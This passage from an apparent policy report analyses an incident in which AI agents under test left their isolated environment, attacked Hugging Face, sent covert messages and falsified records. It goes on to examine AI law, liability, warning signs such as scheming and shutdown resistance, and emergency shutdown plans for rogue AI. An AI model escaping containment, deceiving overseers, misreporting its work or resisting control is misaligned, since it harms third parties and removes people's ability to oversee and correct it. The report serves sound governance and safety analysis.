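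Tucker and colleagues also warn against treating an agent's written reasoning as evidence of intent. The panel says it uses words such as "goal" and "cheat" only as shorthand, but Tucker and colleagues find that it slips into describing motives. A similar dispute followed when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents' message exchanges as "civilizations". Critics said this drew attention away from OpenAI's responsibility. Fortune (2026) agreed that OpenAI should be held accountable but thought the comparison helped non-specialists see the danger.

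The warning is fair about motives but matters less for control, because the text can be useful whether or not a mind produced it. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and then carried on, and a monitor could have searched for such sentences. The text also suggests that people should not rely on agents to raise the alarm. According to Platformer, METR's search found only three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human.

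The two explanations fit different parts of the incident. Training and impossible tasks largely explain why the agents started the attack, while the 68 days were almost entirely due to how OpenAI organised itself. Better alignment might have prevented the attack, but the on-call staff in June would still not have known whom to ring. The panel goes too far in its press release when it says that the traditional model of safeguarding is "unravelling". One important safeguard, the isolated test environment, did fail, but others were never switched on, and we cannot tell from the incident how well those would have worked.

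Liability probably deserves more weight than the panel gives it, at least for incidents of this size. The panel's brief, as Tucker and colleagues quote it, lists causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one firm as difficulties. In this case, OpenAI has admitted that its agents caused the incident, published a list of safeguards it had left out, and caused losses it could presumably pay. Criminal liability is less certain. The security expert Marcus Hutchins says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking offences depend on knowing access, and OpenAI may not have intended any. A civil claim also requires an identified defendant, and Hugging Face learned that OpenAI was responsible only after OpenAI had examined its own systems. A developer that kept worse records or was less honest might not have been identified.

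Hutchins and others suspected a publicity stunt because the announcement also advertised how capable the models were. The timing counts against that, since Hugging Face had disclosed the breach and contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew it was responsible. OpenAI may still have presented the incident to its own advantage.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited Wijk and colleagues in for two days at the end of July and invited them back twice, for a total of six days on site. It gave them about 1,300 full transcripts of agents at work and let them question nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They call the exercise an excellent precedent, and it was unusually open for the industry.

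The scope was narrow, however. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. That leaves out the first six weeks of unauthorised messages and the last six days before the alert that exposed them. OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies were also out of scope, as was the effectiveness of its safeguards, according to Greenblatt (2026). Outsiders have therefore examined only about one week of the agents' activity. The public still has only OpenAI's account of the delay, which is the most important part for governance.

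OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise in the report. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

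Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These assistants made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an assistant failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. The investigators found no sign that the assistant had lied, but they could not rule out deception. Over 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they may have missed subtler ones.

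Members of the US Congress have asked for more information. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the investigators' access and how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites over several weeks. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* reports a separate inquiry by another senator.

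METR had described a fuller kind of investigation on 28 July, the day before its staff first arrived at OpenAI. It called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and examine the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the inquiries or at least reviewing them closely. These researchers would be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. Ideally they would also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

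That last experiment could settle questions that investigators cannot settle from transcripts alone. OpenAI believes that agents began sending unauthorised messages because it had trained them to work in teams on other tasks. If so, removing the team training should make the messages rarer. If it does not, OpenAI may be correcting the wrong thing. But a large retraining experiment is expensive, and METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. Containment can also make an inquiry harder. OpenAI sensibly stopped all use of the main model on 25 July, but investigators would need to run it again with safeguards in place.

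Developers will object that inquiries of this kind expose trade secrets, and that fear of being investigated may lead companies to disclose less. The objection about disclosure is a good one while disclosure is voluntary, but it would be much weaker if the law, rather than the company under investigation, decided which incidents get an inquiry, as already happens after plane crashes.

### Why incidents give no rates

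A single case can refute a claim that something cannot happen. After July 2026, nobody can reasonably say that today's agents are unable to leave a well-guarded test environment, or that separate agents will not coordinate unless told to. Incidents can also reveal a sequence of failures that no laboratory would have thought to set up, such as an alert that staff correctly understood and then dismissed. But a hospital or a furniture maker cannot use these incidents to estimate how likely its own agent is to do any of this.

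AISI's figures come closest to a rate, because AISI reports how many runs it made. Agents exceeded their task in nine of 43 runs (21%) with Mythos 5 and one of 35 (3%) with GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that misbehaved. These runs were not independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort. The agents also had a hard task, open internet access and safeguards switched off, and AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour would be in other settings.

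Most collections of incidents don't record the total number of runs, and they miss incidents that went undetected or undisclosed. Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents in a year. The first detects 80% of them and discloses 90% of those, so the public hears of 72. The second detects 20% and discloses half of those, so the public hears of 10. Ranking the two by reported incidents would make the more careful developer look about seven times as dangerous.

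Public databases add another selection effect. The OECD's entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so the monitor's counts partly reflect what journalists find interesting. It is also unclear what to count. The attack on Hugging Face could be counted as one incident, 700 agents or 17,600 actions.

Pooling incident reports would help to find patterns. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern, and it declines to estimate the probability of a severe loss of control. Calculating incident rates would also require developers to report how many agents they ran, for how long and with which safeguards, and what share of planted violations their monitoring caught.

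## Reviews of law and institutions: what rules exist and what they miss

Whether a company must report how its agents misbehave depends on where it does business and how large it is. The EU has a general statute, the AI Act. California has a narrower one, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), for developers of the most advanced models. The US federal government has no comparable statute, although it kept several models from the public for part of 2026. China regulates AI services offered to the public, while Singapore and the UK rely mainly on guidance and existing law.

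A legal review can show what these rules require and whom they leave out, but not whether they prevent harm, which also depends on inspectors, budgets and what companies do when nobody checks. Most of the rules are too new to have much of a record.

### How agents fit the EU's AI Act

The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. An agent counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use falls in one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) found that the Act covers most agents but suits them badly. The Act assumes that a company can describe a system fully before selling it, that the risks then stay roughly the same, and that everyone involved has a clear role.

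An agent's risks depend largely on the tools and permissions it gets later. Suppose the furniture maker gives its invoice agent access to personnel files and has it rank staff for redundancy. The agent has moved from a use the Act does not list as high-risk to one it does, without anybody releasing a new product. Under the Act, the company that changed the purpose becomes the system's provider, with a provider's duties, and the original provider must help unless it had clearly ruled out such uses. But a furniture maker is unlikely to realise that it now provides high-risk AI. In one study that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, even experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI under the Act's categories.

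Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something goes wrong, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this is feasible for many agents, because people cannot follow their behaviour in real time and some actions are irreversible. The article also expects overseers to stay aware that people rely too much on automated output. This awareness is a modest safeguard, since the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had it and still missed most of the hidden defects.

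Article 26 covers deployers, who are closest to what the agent does, but requires less of them. Suppose the maker of a hiring agent specifies that a person should read every tenth rejection. The employer must appoint a competent overseer with the necessary training and authority, monitor the agent, and suspend it if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the article does not clearly oblige the employer to have anyone read the rejections.

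Wang (2026) is more favourable to the deployer's freedom. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, he argues that the organisation that authorises an action and bears its consequences should have the final say, because it knows the contracts, local rules and people involved. He is promoting his own control scheme based on this idea, but the argument is sensible. A model developer does not know whether a particular hospital should reorder oxygen today. But the hospital knows little about how the model behaves, and Gardhouse and colleagues find the Act's disclosure duties too limited to inform it. Companies that make an agent's tools, such as a payment plug-in, fall outside the Act's main categories.

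Neither article applies yet. In June 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. The first delay is 16 months. At the doubling times the UN panel cites, the tasks agents can complete would become five to 16 times longer in that period.

The duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and 21 others have signed it, and Meta has refused. Signatories must assess four risks, including loss of control, for their most advanced models, and must test models with the tools an agent would have. But the code contains little on controlling agents once they are running,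 and does not cover emergency stops, for example.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already do something similar. With this approach, regulators don't have to guess what an agent will be used for, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it may not cover a highly capable agent from a small company.

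### Permission to deploy

No EU authority has to approve an AI system before it goes on sale. Providers classify their own systems and, in most cases, check their own compliance. China is stricter about services for the public. Since 2023, it has required providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Chinese rules were written largely to regulate content, and they exempt systems that a company uses only internally, which include many agents.

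Singapore's governance framework for agents, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks beforehand and keep people meaningfully accountable, but it is voluntary. The UK leaves agents to its existing regulators. Its data protection law, for instance, gives people a right to human intervention when a significant decision about them is fully automated.

The US government began approving models before any law set out how it should do so. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to advanced models and stated that it created no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which removed them from public access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* mentions a disagreement over a security flaw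 that adversaries might exploit. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's response to the government's concerns. Later that month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners at the government's request, and in July it got clearance for a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, accepts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But it objects that a president could use unpublished rules to favour a party or a company. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still secret by October and that it was unclear which models it covered. Just Security argued that the June order could not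 have created mandatory licensing without a basis in statute.

The episode is good evidence that a government can take a model off the market within days of its release. It is unclear whether this made anyone safer, because outsiders don't know what a model had to pass to be approved. The approvals also cover only the model itself, so once it is on general release, nobody needs permission to connect it to a bank account or a hospital's ordering system.

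### Three bills in Congress

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

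| Proposal | What the government could block | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Dangerous models, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | The release of any advanced model without approval | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Models that seem unacceptably dangerous, and growth in capabilities beyond set bounds | Government evaluators inside the companies |

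A rule requiring approval before release would not have covered the model that did most of the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release it. The SAFE draft comes closer because it also requires tests before internal deployment, but even that might have failed, since the agents attacked Hugging Face during a safety test. A rule for such cases would have to cover test conditions, such as isolation and monitoring.

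The SAFE draft is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Most of its measures, apart from emergency orders, would take effect only after 18 months, longer than the EU's postponement for listed uses.

### Identifying agents and their operators

Binding law is thinnest on identifying individual AI agents and who is behind them. The AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. A bank can learn from a label that a message came from a machine, but not whose machine it was or what its owner authorised. The EU will eventually have a mostly public register of high-risk systems, but it will list products, not the individual agents that send payment orders. The Code of Practice includes identification methods among the safeguards developers may choose to adopt.

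An identification rule could have helped Hugging Face in July 2026, when it needed to know who was behind the agents on its servers. But agents that steal other people's logins would not present their own credentials. Identification rules help most with agents that are working normally, and with tracing a misbehaving agent through the accounts its operator had to register.

### Testing and outside review

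Under the Code of Practice, independent evaluators help assess advanced models, but developers can choose the methods they consider appropriate. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and has no power to block a release. In the United States, six companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

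Mandatory testing would also require staff to run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), says that a pre-release testing requirement is only as strong as the agency that carries it out. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff across six units in late 2025, and only some of those staff work on safety or enforcement. METR employs 30 people, who work almost entirely on the risks of agents. Gardhouse and colleagues also compared base salaries for technical staff. The AI Office pays $52,000 to $109,000 for senior roles, the UK institute $126,000 to $175,000, and METR $200,000 to $340,000. Leading AI companies pay even more. Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for how the AI Office will get the computing power it needs for tests.

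For now, outside review mostly happens when a developer invites it. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is one of the better examples. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

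The reviewers therefore agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but undermined much of the case for it. This matters because safeguards that keep one model safe may also work for its successor, while a finding that a model is too weak to do much harm has to be made again for each new model. The review also revealed that the withheld examples pointed the other way, which readers of Anthropic's public report could not have known. Anthropic was not obliged to allow the review or to act on it.

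OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for self-governance, because the company gave up a planned release to follow its own rules. The model was due out in October 2026, but OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

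But this is a single decision, made two months after the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, no US law required anyone else to check that the new model met the standard the earlier one had missed. We also cannot tell how many models companies have released after similar results. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, CSIS sees an emerging consensus that developers should publish their safety frameworks. SB 53 requires the largest developers to do so, which makes it harder for them to weaken their rules quietly, but they still write those rules themselves.

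### Reporting incidents

Under California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027, allows 72 hours. China's general cybersecurity rules give most network operators four hours to report a serious incident, whether or not AI caused it.

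The definitions in SB 53 are a bigger problem than speed. A loss of control is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring is also reportable, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have argued that the attack on Hugging Face met neither definition. Nobody was hurt, and the developer is the first to judge whether the agents' behaviour raised the risk of catastrophe enough.

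According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have broadened this coverage to near misses by not requiring actual harm, but narrowed it by leaving out deception. The state laws also define a catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident, so small harms from thousands of agents would not count, however large the total.

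In the EU, providers must report serious incidents once they can establish a causal link to their system or model. With agents, finding that link may be the slowest step. If an agent built on one company's model uses a second company's tool on a third company's server, each company may hold part of the explanation. A provider of a high-risk system must investigate, but the AI Act does not specifically require it to report its findings. The Code of Practice asks more of model developers. Few of these duties cover deployers, and none provides the totals needed to calculate incident rates.

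### Who pays: a worked case

Suppose a furniture maker, the user, orders timber through an AI purchasing agent. A software firm, the deployer, sells the service, which runs on another company's model. The furniture maker asks for 400 oak boards at the best price. The agent starts a sub-agent to compare offers, but the sub-agent misreads a unit and the agent orders 4,000 boards. The timber merchant acted in good faith and holds the furniture maker to the order. The furniture maker resells the surplus but still loses $60,000.

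No court will order an AI sub-agent to pay damages, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal dismissed Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. California has gone further since January 2026 by barring companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company can still argue that it was not careless or that its system did not cause the harm.

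The furniture maker's best claim is against the deployer, which decided that the agent could start sub-agents and place orders without confirmation. But suppose their contract limits the deployer's liability to a year's fees, or $6,000. The furniture maker has no contract with the developer, and without one, a business in many countries cannot recover a purely financial loss caused by negligence. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software but compensate only individuals. So the furniture maker probably bears the remaining $54,000, even though the deployer could have prevented the loss most cheaply by requiring confirmation for unusually large orders.

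In a variant of this case, the sub-agent cannot get a price from the merchant's website, so it breaks in and damages the merchant's ordering system, again at a cost of $60,000. The merchant never agreed to any limit on liability and can sue all three companies. But it has to show which of them was careless, and the evidence is in logs it doesn't have. The developer can say that it trained the model not to break into systems, the deployer that it relied on the developer's assurances, and the user that it only asked for boards.

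Suppose a court divides responsibility for a merchant's $60,000 loss among the deployer (50%, or $30,000), the developer (30%, or $18,000) and the user (20%, or $12,000). If the deployer is a bankrupt start-up that can pay nothing, how much the merchant recovers depends on local law. The merchant loses $30,000 if each party owes only its own share, but recovers everything if each can be made to pay the whole amount, because the developer and user then cover the deployer's share.

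The SAFE draft would simplify the second case by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The merchant could claim directly from the developer, which is the company most likely to have money and best able to change the model. But the developer did not choose the permissions or see the request, and if it always pays, deployers have less reason to be careful. Letting the developer recover part of the money from a careless deployer would solve much of this problem. The proposal would probably not help the furniture maker in the first case, because it was a customer and not a third party.

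Courts have decided too few cases about agents to show how these rules work in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly criticizes a blueprint for federal law because it states liability for severe harm as a single principle and leaves the workable standard for later.

### Authority to stop a system

EU authorities have broad powers on paper. They can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a system, and can sometimes ask other companies to cut off the connections through which customers reach it. The Commission has similar powers over general-purpose models but needs national authorities' help with any physical enforcement. Powers over high-risk systems will matter mainly once the postponed duties apply. China can order a provider to suspend a service. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 but cannot halt a model under that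 statute. The federal export controls of June 2026 remain the clearest American example of a government stopping a model already in use.

Most of these powers are also blunt, because withdrawing a model stops every agent that runs on it. Targeting a single deployer is often better, but the AI Act relies largely on deployers to suspend their own agents. Orders under these powers also cannot reach open-weight copies. The unpublished US framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

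### Slowing down or withholding permission

In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues argue that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods to maximise a reward, and should control the resources needed to build them. If people might withhold the reward, such an agent has reason to take control of it away from them. They argue that testing does not solve this problem, because a test that gives the agent a real chance to escape control is dangerous, and in a test without that chance, the agent may recognise the situation and behave well.

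The argument about testing has held up, since models do sometimes detect tests. The paper's category of long-term planners is harder to apply, because today's agents start as language models that predict text, and developers then train them with rewards on longer and longer tasks. It is unclear at what point such an agent enters the category, and a ban requires defining that point before anyone crosses it.

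Others want to slow the whole field. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of July 2026, is part of this debate, and by December the idea had appeared in a draft bill. The bill, SAFE, would let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or the inputs it uses, and require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

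The usual objection to such rules is that they make a country less competitive. RANE, in *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), warns that American limits on releasing and exporting models could slow innovation and help Chinese rivals sell theirs. OpenAI complied with the request to limit GPT-5.6, but said that government control of access should not become the long-term default. The objection is serious for a limit that only one country adopts, especially when capable open-weight models are available from abroad. It applies much less to rules about permissions, logs and stop buttons. For example, requiring a hospital's ordering agent to ask before spending $50,000 doesn't put the country behind in AI.

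The limit would also be difficult to enforce, and how difficult depends on what it measures. A cap on the length of tasks an agent can complete would be unreliable, because estimates of that length are uncertain. A cap on the rate of growth would be somewhat easier to check, since the reanalysis of METR's data found the doubling time much steadier. But that rate describes the field over several years, and a single company's next model could still improve much faster. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, because regulators can count chips more easily than they can measure capabilities, but it would become less strict as developers learned to do more with the same hardware.

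### Agreements between countries

A limit shared by several countries would weaken the competition objection, but no international agreement sets one yet. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. A working incident channel would be valuable even without an agreement on limits, because a government under attack by AI agents needs to know quickly whether a foreign state sent them. Neither government has shown publicly that the channel works.

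Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The EU took far longer than a year to pass its AI Act, even though it already had a parliament and a court, and the Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply.

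## Exercises and comparisons with other industries: preparing for emergencies

An emergency could come before any of these rules or agreements takes effect. AI safety research has focused on preventing a loss of control, and a few researchers have only recently started to plan for what people would do after one. No government has yet had to respond to a catastrophic loss of control, so the evidence consists of written plans, simulated crises and the experience of industries that have long had to stop dangerous systems quickly.

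### The stages of a response

Plans for AI emergencies use stages taken from computer security. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, lists detection, verification, response and recovery, and divides response into containment and removal of the threat. The table applies these stages to an invented case in which AI agents that order supplies for hospitals in several countries start buying up medicines and ignore instructions to stop.

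| Stage | Question to settle | Who acts first | Who may have to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is something wrong? | Hospitals and the agents' developer | Suppliers who notice strange orders |
| Verification | Is this a fault, an attack or a loss of control? | The developer | Government testers and cybersecurity agencies |
| Containment | What can people stop, and at what cost? | Hospitals and the developer | Cloud companies, and ministers if networks have to go down |
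| Removal | Will it start again when the restrictions end? | The developer and security teams | Authorities in other countries |
| Recovery | What has to work again first? | Hospitals and suppliers | Governments |

Containment and removal are separate stages because a contained system may still exist. If the authorities reconnect the hospitals' agents before anyone finds the cause, the buying may resume.

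Gruetzemacher thinks that, without major regulation, only developers are likely to stop a hostile system before governments have to restrict infrastructure. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, from the American research organisation RAND, suggests formal escalation routes at cloud providers and high-risk deployers too. Governments would struggle to check a developer's account because, as the think tank CNAS (2025) points out, technical expertise in advanced AI remains concentrated in a handful of companies. A developer may therefore have to raise an alarm that damages its own business, and few outsiders could tell if it stayed silent.

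### Warning signs

The Institute for Security and Technology has adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose seven behaviours to watch for:

- scheming, which means covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned;
- manipulating operators or vulnerable users;
- deceiving people, including by leaving out key information;
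- resisting shutdown, correction or replacement;
- acquiring resources without authorisation;
- competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation;
- drifting away from aligned behaviour over time.

Evidence of these behaviours determines a warning level from 0 to 5. At level 1, researchers have seen them only in experiments. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across several deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more of the behaviours in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, the means of control have fundamentally failed. In February 2026 Tkeshelashvili and colleagues reported that all seven behaviours had appeared both in experiments and in real use, which rules out levels 0 and 1.

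The scale gives officials and engineers a common vocabulary, but the attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it would be to apply. The agents acquired resources without permission, falsified records and harmed another company, which suggests level 4. But they did so during a test of an unreleased model, and tests belong at level 1, so two careful analysts could rate the best-documented case so far three levels apart.

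A warning level also needs an agreed response. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on which warning signs are best. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms, so people still need to verify its alerts. Suppose one suspicious event in 1,000 is a real loss of control, and a detector flags 95% of the real cases and 1% of the others. Only about 9% of its alerts would be real. Whether anybody should act on a 9% chance depends on how disruptive or expensive the response would be.

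### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher plans only for incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly. If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is useless by definition, so he would put all the effort into preventing such incidents. He also distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accidental loss, systems interact too fast or depend on one another too closely, and breaking the connection between them ends the incident. In an adversarial loss, an AI system works against the people trying to contain it and adapts to what they do.

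Circuit breakers, which act automatically and are quick to reset, are the appropriate response to accidents. Threats from adversaries require escalation, in which officials authorise each step and keep it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. Each type of response has three classes.

| Class | Scale of the measures | Accident | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic shutdown, compulsory human checks | Closer monitoring, isolating the system |
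| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks | Cutting off computing and networks, together with other countries |
| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production |

Companies could install many circuit breakers now with little political difficulty. Gruetzemacher generally excludes them from class 2 shutdowns, though, because a false alarm could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. A class 2 shutdown would therefore need very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level.

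Responders have to know which kind of incident they are facing, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he has not worked out how they would tell. Months after the attack on Hugging Face, experts who had transcripts to read still disagreed about whether misaligned agents or a careless company were to blame. An official on duty would have only hours to decide. It seems safer to start with measures that suit both kinds of incident, such as isolating the affected system, and to reset nothing until somebody has checked for an adversary.

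His accidental category also includes gradual loss of control through dependence on AI, which he calls slow capture. Circuit breakers don't protect against this, because when a planning office, for example, slowly hands its work to agents, no single event could set off an alarm.

The proposed threshold also has a timing problem. Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures when the damage from the incident exceeds roughly what the measures would cause. Suppose containment would cost $1 billion and take three hours to arrange, while the damage doubles every hour. If officials wait until the damage reaches $1 billion, it will be $8 billion by the time containment begins. They should compare the cost with the damage they expect containment to prevent, which is much harder to estimate.

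### Whether resilience makes it easier to act

Gruetzemacher claims that preparing society for shutdowns reduces the risk from AI, even if it doesn't change the AI itself. Leaders who know that hospitals and food supplies can get through a shutdown are more likely to order one in time.

Suppose shutting down a region's data centres costs $20 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage if the threat is real. On average, a shutdown is then worthwhile only if the threat is more than 20% likely to be real. An alert from the detector in the earlier example has only a 9% chance of being real, so officials would have to verify it first, while the damage may be growing. If backups and manual procedures cut the cost of a shutdown to $5 billion, the threshold falls to 5%, and officials could act on the alert first and verify it afterwards.

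But the example assumes that a shutdown works. If it has only an even chance of stopping the system, the threshold rises to 10%, and the same alert is no longer enough to justify a shutdown. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) gives reason to doubt that the most drastic measures would work. It examines three that the United States might in theory take alone against an AI system that had spread around the world.

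- Nuclear explosions at high altitude could damage electronics, but nobody knows how well this would work. They would also cripple infrastructure that people need and could start a nuclear war.
- A global internet shutdown would face formidable technical obstacles and severely disrupt essential services, and probably would not be complete.
- Specialised AI tools for hunting the rogue system remain speculative and could themselves get out of control.

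Vermeer concludes that these measures are unlikely to be reliable, and that planning and prevention therefore matter more. He did not assess local measures, where resilience probably helps most. A hospital can switch off a faulty ordering agent much more easily if it can order medicines by telephone, but no plausible amount of preparation would make the harm from a nuclear explosion small.

The claim also depends on people tolerating false alarms. At the lower threshold, about ten of every eleven shutdowns would be unnecessary. The region would spend about $58 billion on shutdowns for every $100 billion disaster it prevented. The shutdowns would still save money on average, but voters would see a long series of expensive mistakes, and officials might start to ignore the detector.

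Gruetzemacher calls resilience politically tractable, yet he reports that no state has acted on research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. Preparations with other uses may win support more easily. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, presents resilience as part of a competitive national AI strategy, which could appeal to governments that would never agree to slow down.

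Gruetzemacher also wants to make some disasters physically harder to cause. For example, power stations would keep a manual shutdown that no cyberattack can bypass, and robots would stop working unless people regularly renewed their authorisation. Such safeguards don't require outwitting a very capable system, and they would be far cheaper to build in before millions of robots are in use.

Gruetzemacher also argues that strong preparations would deter an AI system from trying to take control. This is the weakest part of his case, because it assumes a system that weighs its chances, and such a system might respond by hiding for longer. He acknowledges that a system expecting to be replaced soon might take large risks.

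### What happened in simulated crises

In a tabletop exercise, participants play officials and discuss how to handle an invented crisis. RAND ran 52 of these in about a year, based on nine scenarios, according to Girven. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the scenario closest to a catastrophic loss of control.

The runs had 50 participants. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, 11 of them in the last run, and the rest were analysts. They played senior members of the National Security Council for two hours, without having to prepare. The scenario begins after a cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A simulated week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, that the agents are spreading around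 the world and taking over factories, and that their motives are unknown.

The players struggled with attribution. If China was responsible, they wanted to deter it from further action, for instance around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to do both. Some steps made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

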